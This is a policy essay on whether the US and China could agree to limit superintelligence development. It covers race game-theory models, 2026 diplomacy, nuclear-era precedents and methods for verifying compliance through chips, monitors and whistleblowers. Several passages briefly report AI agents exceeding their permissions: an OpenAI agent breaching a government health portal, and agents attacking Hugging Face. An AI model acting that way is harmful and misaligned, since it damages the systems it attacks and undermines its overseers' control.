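The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks a treaty makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and retaliate if attacked, but Ash argues that once a rival has secretly built a superintelligence, it is too late to respond. In the post's model, fear of losing makes trust harder but never turns a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of doom is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too.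 If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Ash is therefore right that secret work is the main danger to a treaty, though he overstates how likely doom must be before a treaty is worth having.

One commenter objects that winning might be worth more than the post assumes, because superintelligence could give today's leaders very long lives. If leaders value that as much as they fear extinction, the chance of doom needed to make racing irrational goes back up to 50%.

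Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar threshold. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance to 80%, which adds 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24 to its expected payoff. If the shared harm from an accelerated race is less than 24, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual restraint is also stable.

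In one model, if either country accelerates, both face the full danger. Joining in adds no further danger, so a country always accelerates if its rival does, however great the danger.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 15, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 9 if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least one point more per round from ordinary AI by holding back than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least nine points. So restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant. But a company with better models usually attracts more customers, so accelerating may earn more even before AGI arrives.

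Each country can also threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint when AGI is far enough away and both countries do better by holding back than by racing all out. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, and it comes too late if the cheating country reaches AGI first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research gradually raises the level of AI that is safe to build. When neither company is ahead, both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. They are more likely to pause if they are patient and safety research is faster. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the longer the two countries put off a pause, the harder it becomes to sustain.

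### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, has the most detailed model of a moratorium. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Two states each choose to race with ordinary precautions or to pause and make their AI as safe as possible. Four quantities determine what they should do:

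- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, falls on both states. If either loses control of a superintelligence, each gets −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the laggard wins despite being behind.

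Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that a state that wins by racing faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing faces none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction is often about 5%, but in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These surveys covered AI in general, though, while the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing instead of pausing.

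#### A worked example

This example simplifies the model, uses invented numbers, and is not in the preprint. The two states are equally capable. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins 80% of the time. The winner takes everything (*W* = 1), so a safe loss is worth 0. The table shows what one state can expect.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
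|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.15*C* = 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| This state races | 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.68 − 0.12*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* is below 1.5. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.2 − 0.12*C*, which means *C* is below 7.5.

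If the winner's advantage is half as large (*W* = 0.5), a safe loss is worth 0.5. The same calculation then gives a state 0.75 if both pause, 0.78 − 0.12*C* if it races alone, 0.54 − 0.12*C* if it pauses alone and 0.6375 − 0.15*C* if both race, so both thresholds fall.

| | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is always the best reply | *C* below 1.5 | *C* below 0.25 |
| Mutual pause and mutual race are both stable | *C* from 1.5 to 7.5 | *C* from 0.25 to 3.25 |
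| Pausing is always the best reply | *C* above 7.5 | *C* above 3.25 |

When *W* = 1, a president who thinks human extinction is no worse than Chinese domination has a *C* of 0 and should race. One with a *C* of 10 should pause even if China races, because joining in would raise the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 15%. Between the two thresholds, the decision depends on how sure a state is that its rival will pause. At a *C* of 2, it needs to be about 73% sure before pausing, but at a *C* of 4 it needs to be only 26% sure. A government that is less worried about catastrophe might therefore need stricter inspections before it agrees to pause.

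The assumption that racing adds a 15% risk matters as much as *C*. If racing adds only 5%, the thresholds for *W* = 1 rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to 6.5 and 27.5. An official who expects alignment to be easy can therefore prefer to race even if he thinks extinction would be several times worse than losing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges by varying the risk instead of the cost. Unsafe racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is below about 52%, and safe development is the only one above about 92%. These thresholds are high because an unsafe developer that fails loses its winnings but doesn't harm its competitor. When both would suffer the catastrophe, a much smaller risk is enough to deter unsafe racing.

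#### What a lead changes

Once one state is ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible. In the full model, the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is about 2.718. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale. At σ = 0.1 and with no gap, that gives it an 82% chance of winning, close to the 80% in the example. Putting *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 into the preprint's formulas gives these ranges of *C* for the four worlds:

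| Gap (Δ) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, worries anyone who wants the United States to slow down first. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it alone races. The frontrunner knows this but still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe.

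These results complicate Anthropic's claim that talks with Beijing are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. If both governments have a *C* of 2, a mutual pause is stable when they are level but not at a gap of 0.1 or 0.2, because the laggard expects to lose unless it races. If both have a *C* of 5, a larger lead helps because the frontrunner is willing to pause alone, and the laggard is then frightened enough to pause too. So a longer lead makes agreement easier only if China already strongly fears loss of control. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ, so it is also unclear which row of the table applies.

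Greater uncertainty makes a pause more attractive because racing is less likely to decide who wins. If σ, which measures how much luck affects the result, doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

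### What the models leave out

In the Roussel model, even a mutual pause ends with one state safely building superintelligence and gaining the winner's advantage. That is closer to a careful race than to the halt in MIRI's treaty. If a real halt also prevented either side from dominating the other, it would be more attractive than the model implies, at least to the state that expected to lose. But a pause might not remove all the risk, although the model assumes it does. If alignment takes longer than the pause lasts, the state that resumes first could still lose control.

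Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues model private companies as making their own choices. A government might prefer a pause while its companies prefer to race, because a company gets most of the profit from winning but suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that danger usually rises with the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. A treaty between two governments that both want to pause could therefore fail if one of them can't restrain its companies.

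Most of the models also assume that each side knows how capable the other is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Their set-up is similar to that of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. This result is compatible with Armstrong and his co-authors' warning about too much information, which concerns companies trying to win a race, where a company that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions. When companies are instead trying to keep an agreement, seeing that a partner is complying gives them less reason to cheat.

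In the models, a state can only race or pause, not form a cautious coalition, so they cannot show whether a coalition is better than a treaty. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety. They expect this to be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not done the calculations. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a series of models and finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

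All these models use invented values for *W* and *C*. The short measured lead and the difficulty of disarming a nuclear power suggest that *W* is below 1, which makes restraint easier. Nobody can measure *C*, because it depends on how a government compares extinction with defeat. Governments also act on their beliefs, which may differ. In the worked example with *W* = 1, if Washington has a *C* of 10 and Beijing a *C* of 1, Washington pauses, Beijing races, and Beijing has an 80% chance of winning.

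## Whether the United States and China would accept limits

The race models rest on guesses about how much each government fears a catastrophe compared with defeat. The two governments' statements and actions are better evidence, though still indirect. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither government has offered to limit how capable its AI becomes.

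### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

The first concrete results came in September, through the trade negotiations. According to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the lead negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session. During Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two presidents announced the dialogue, a second session by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

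The two governments published almost the same text but gave their dialogue different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but a ban on "superintelligence" would need a careful definition because American officials use the term for AI in general.

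Trump was not seeking limits on AI when he went into the summit. He wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI's development must always be under human control.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as a next step, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had been blunter in September, saying that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).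 Six days after the New York speech, Washington tightened its chip controls, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful handling. He then said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation that might hold it back, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

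Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Presidents Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could reach a bilateral agreement there, but a wider one looks unlikely. The United States was already stripping down the summit's agenda in July, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

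### Three kinds of agreement

| Subject | What the governments have agreed | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A dialogue and a channel for warnings | A threshold for reporting, and companies that report to their own governments |
| Military use | On Bessent's account, no major operation without a person involved | A joint text, a meaning for "major" and some way to check |
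| Development | Nothing | A limit on training, research or chips that both accept |

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Voice of America that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is realistic, since Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report incidents, which the American task force has begun to do.

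A warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally got into the control system of a Chinese power grid, and Washington called first to explain how to shut it down, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. But a government that had ordered a real attack could make the same call, so neither side will rely on these warnings in a crisis until the other has a record of giving honest ones.

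A channel between Washington and Beijing also has to stay open. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on better crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it has senior officials who meet regularly, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

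The military understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, since it would cover other major operations. So far, the evidence for it is Bessent's description. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. Xi's published remarks are about keeping AI in general under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

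"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved even though the software has made most of the decisions. Rendall and colleagues add that a state losing ground to its rivals might be tempted to automate more, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system for nuclear launches as a precedent.

Both governments could accept these measures because neither weakens their position in the AI competition. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American developers needed to keep their lead. A limit on development would affect that competition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

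### What China is asking for

Chinese officials call for international rules much more often than American officials do. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards. In September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United Nations should play the central role and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). He described the talks as a way to help AI develop so that it benefits people widely.

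None of this is a request for slower development. The Global Times attacked Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which would have kept the chip controls. Any limit fixed at today's levels would also leave China behind. After the Global Times raised the new chip rule, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the newspaper that Washington must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. Beijing may therefore want relief from the controls before it discusses any limit, while Washington sees them as its best way to stay ahead.

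Outsiders can't tell how much China would give up to get the rules it asks for. China risks little by proposing global governance while Trump is certain to refuse. If an American president offered a specific cap on training, with inspectors in both countries, outsiders would learn much more from China's answer than they do from its speeches. American officials who say China would never accept a limit have not tested that claim either.

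Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, argues that the two countries should agree on terminology for AI risks before they try to set red lines. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why. It counts as "loss of control" if the term means that agents exceeded their permissions, but not if it means that people could no longer correct the agents, because OpenAI shut them down. Two governments could promise to prevent loss of control and still disagree about whether it had already happened.

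The drawback is that diplomats might spend two years on a glossary while the models it describes become obsolete. They could start with a few terms the incident channel needs anyway and leave the harder ones until later.

### What the public wants

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could cite the survey to support either a treaty or a race.

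In a Future of Life Institute survey in the autumn of 2025, 64% of Americans said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. A harder question is whether the United States should stop if China might be cheating.

Chinese people seem more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The statement was also about products people use today, so someone could agree with it and still want to ban superintelligence.

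American voters may slow AI for reasons that have little to do with safety or China. State lawmakers are proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because communities object to the noise, the water use and the cost of electricity. Pennsylvania now requires developers who want state permits to get local approval first and to commit to keeping energy affordable. Rules like these could hold back American companies but not Chinese ones, the kind of limit Trump and Bessent most dislike.

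### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a global AI treaty is the American attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United Nations set up a commission on the subject that January, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

An American committee whose most influential scientist was Robert Oppenheimer worked out the technical plan. It concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes, because a country could use the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations or bombs. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to prove what a secret plant was for, because any plant outside the authority's control would be illegal. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on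 its territory, others would also have access to bomb material.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later, on 19 June. He wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, then discussing controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto because it expected the Western majority at the United Nations to outvote it otherwise.

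Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

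The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A better negotiator might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already brought him American designs. He may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. So the plan's failure is only weak evidence that the order of the steps, or the veto, prevented an agreement.

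Agreeing to limit AI is easier in some ways than agreeing to limit atomic bombs was in 1946, and harder in others. The United States and China both have advanced models, so they could stop development at the same time, and neither would have to disarm while the other stayed armed. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the quarrel over the veto by giving each country one, although this weakens its inspections. But AI companies in both countries have customers and investors, while no company made money from atomic bombs in 1946. Everyone also knew then what an atomic bomb could do to a city. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible, or thinks it will be easy to control, has much less reason to give anything up.

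### A treaty that lasted and one that hid a weapons programme

The superpowers had more success with a more limited agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, so they didn't need inspectors. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The three countries kept to the ban's main terms, and radioactive fallout fell sharply.

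But the ban did not stop the arms race. All three kept testing underground, and France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb the following year and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A similar agreement on AI would ban the activities that outsiders can most easily see and allow the rest. It would be worth having if those activities were also the dangerous ones, as very large training runs might be. But a training run produces no fallout for a foreign laboratory to detect, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

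The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Some of the Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. In a trust dilemma, that belief can lead a country to break an agreement it would otherwise keep.

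The United States could survive this cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred attack. That deterrence was part of why it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. Nuclear weapons might not protect a country whose rival secretly built superintelligence.

### What might change their minds

A serious accident is the most obvious thing that might lead the two countries to accept limits, and past accidents give some evidence of how governments respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident channel followed in September. The attack was probably not the only reason for the channel, but the channel was a fitting response to it. The Chernobyl disaster is a closer parallel. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Five months later governments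 adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents quickly, but they did not agree to stop building reactors.

The United States and China may not accept limits on the technology itself until they have had a worse scare. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which showed Kennedy and Khrushchev how easily they could stumble into a nuclear war. Their governments set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban in August. Public anger about fallout had been growing for years, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so they had drafts ready when the leaders wanted one. This history supports having diplomats prepare an AI treaty now, even though neither president would sign it today.

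An AI accident might also make the rivalry worse. If a Chinese model caused a blackout in Texas, many Americans would conclude that the United States needed a larger lead. Bessent already calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An accident would be most likely to change both governments' minds if people in both countries blamed the technology. That could happen if an American and a Chinese developer each lost control of similar agents within a few months.

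New leaders could change whether the two countries accept limits, even without an accident. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor might be more willing to accept limits on AI, or less willing to trust Beijing. A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so some senators who now want to win the AI race would have to vote to limit it.

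## Whether compliance with limits could be verified

A president who asked the Senate to approve limits on AI would have to explain how the United States would find out if China broke them. Verifying compliance would involve finding AI chips, working out what they are being used for, and detecting forbidden research that needs hardly any chips.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find, and engineers have begun testing devices that could show what known chips are doing. A small hidden site is much harder to find, and better algorithms would make such a site more dangerous.

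| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it reveals to the other side | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought new chips | Smuggled chips and old, untraced ones | Customers and order sizes | Partly |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Location and size | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, and chips running when they should be off | Sites that nobody thinks to inspect | Potentially code, designs and staff | Yes, with permission |
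| Devices on or near chips | Forbidden work on known chips | Chips with no device attached | Very little if they work as intended | Only as designs and early tests |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects of any size | Well-kept secrets | Whatever the spies find | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff disclose | Yes |

### Finding the chips

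Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this tracking would be enough today to keep new chips from disappearing, if governments could also halt production at any factory that escaped it.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

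*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its responses to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a response arrives within ten milliseconds of a server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from that server. Governments could test the method on exported chips before they needed it for a treaty. But a disconnected chip doesn't respond, so inspectors would know it was missing but couldn't use this method to find it.

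Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four of the smaller ones.

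Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a cryptocurrency mine. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, whereas they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

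### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, check the cables and confirm that machines are off. MIRI's draft agreement would give them continuous physical access at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could later reduce the number of inspections.

Nobody can tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, and an inspector who could read the code might steal it. Lawfare suggests using software for the sensitive checks. Both sides can examine a program beforehand to make sure it passes on only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how two parties could inspect such code.

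*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of monitoring: features built into the chips, sensors outside them, and network taps. Built-in features would reveal the most about what the chips were doing, but China would have to trust American chips, and owners might have to replace older ones. Sensors and network taps could be added to existing data centres.

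*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test of a power sensor that measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. Software used five seconds of data at a time to distinguish training from running a finished model and from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy. One method of disguising the training reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but the researchers raised it to at least 98% by adding a rule.

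Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It learns what permitted work looks like in a chip's supply current and flags everything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a small model, and did not include an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to evade the monitor. The monitor can also fail without warning if the owner contaminates the recordings of permitted work that it learns from.

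False alarms become a bigger problem when many chips are monitored. If 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain, however, because it is based on only one alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

Network taps would record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap that gives inspectors only a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data is altered. The owner keeps the originals. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data through a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

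Inspectors would not have to check everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device is mainly meant to stop an owner from getting the results of secret work out of the building, and it does nothing about data centres inspectors don't know about.

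In a related working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. The United States and China would therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. The treaty would soon collapse if the United States treated every mismatch as a violation, but if it accepted every excuse, China could cheat and blame the equipment.

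These devices are not ready for use in a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected limits on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then, so the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in Shenzhen may be hard to verify too.

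MIRI's treaty could start sooner because its inspectors could order an owner to switch off chips that the inspectors could not check. Confirming that a data centre is off is much easier than working out what it is computing. But switching off large numbers of chips would interrupt ordinary AI services, so governments that wanted to keep those services would have a reason to pay for better verification devices.

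### People who know about a secret project

Spies and whistleblowers can expose a project that has no visible data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks they would probably be the best way to find covert work. Scher, who also helped write MIRI's draft, suggests large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

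Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. That convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown that the devices reliably identify liars.

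A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 200 staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. With 20 staff, the chance falls to 18%. A government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the real chances might be lower. They would also fall if AI did most of the research, so that the project needed fewer people.

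Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: three kinds of device, plus intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if countries developed it fully. That is plausible for a known data centre, but a hidden one would have no devices attached, so finding it would depend mostly on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those three layers unclear.

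### How large would a hidden site have to be?

Suppose a government secretly trains a model for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, on H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. One chip then performs

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 15.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing a training limit by this number gives how many chips are needed to reach the limit. The power figures are based on one kilowatt per chip, consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate.

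| Training limit (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 megawatts | Probably, unless the owner disguised it |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 megawatts | Very probably |

MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, so someone could break the rule with 160 hidden chips, which would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. *A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10²⁷, which only a very large site could exceed in six months. A loose limit is therefore easier to verify than a strict one, but it lets everyone legally train more capable models.

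Another advantage of MIRI's low limit is that a cheat who slightly exceeds it is still far behind today's frontier. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, a government with 160 hidden chips would need 500 years to train one. This advantage depends on how far the limit is below the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is.

The draft has a bigger gap for further training of existing models. On the same assumptions, 16 chips could reach the limit for such training in six months. Owners are allowed to keep that many outside monitored facilities, so they would not have to hide any.

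### A fixed limit gets weaker

MIRI's figure for how quickly better algorithms weaken a training limit comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Their data covered language models released up to 2023, so newer training methods might have changed the rate since.

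Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10²⁷ operations, which requires a site with 160,000 chips. Once the computation required has halved four times, 10,000 chips would be enough, and satellites could easily miss a site any smaller than that. Four halvings would take 32 months at Epoch's central estimate, and 20 to 56 months across its confidence interval. So governments might sign a treaty they can verify and lose that ability within one four-year presidential term.

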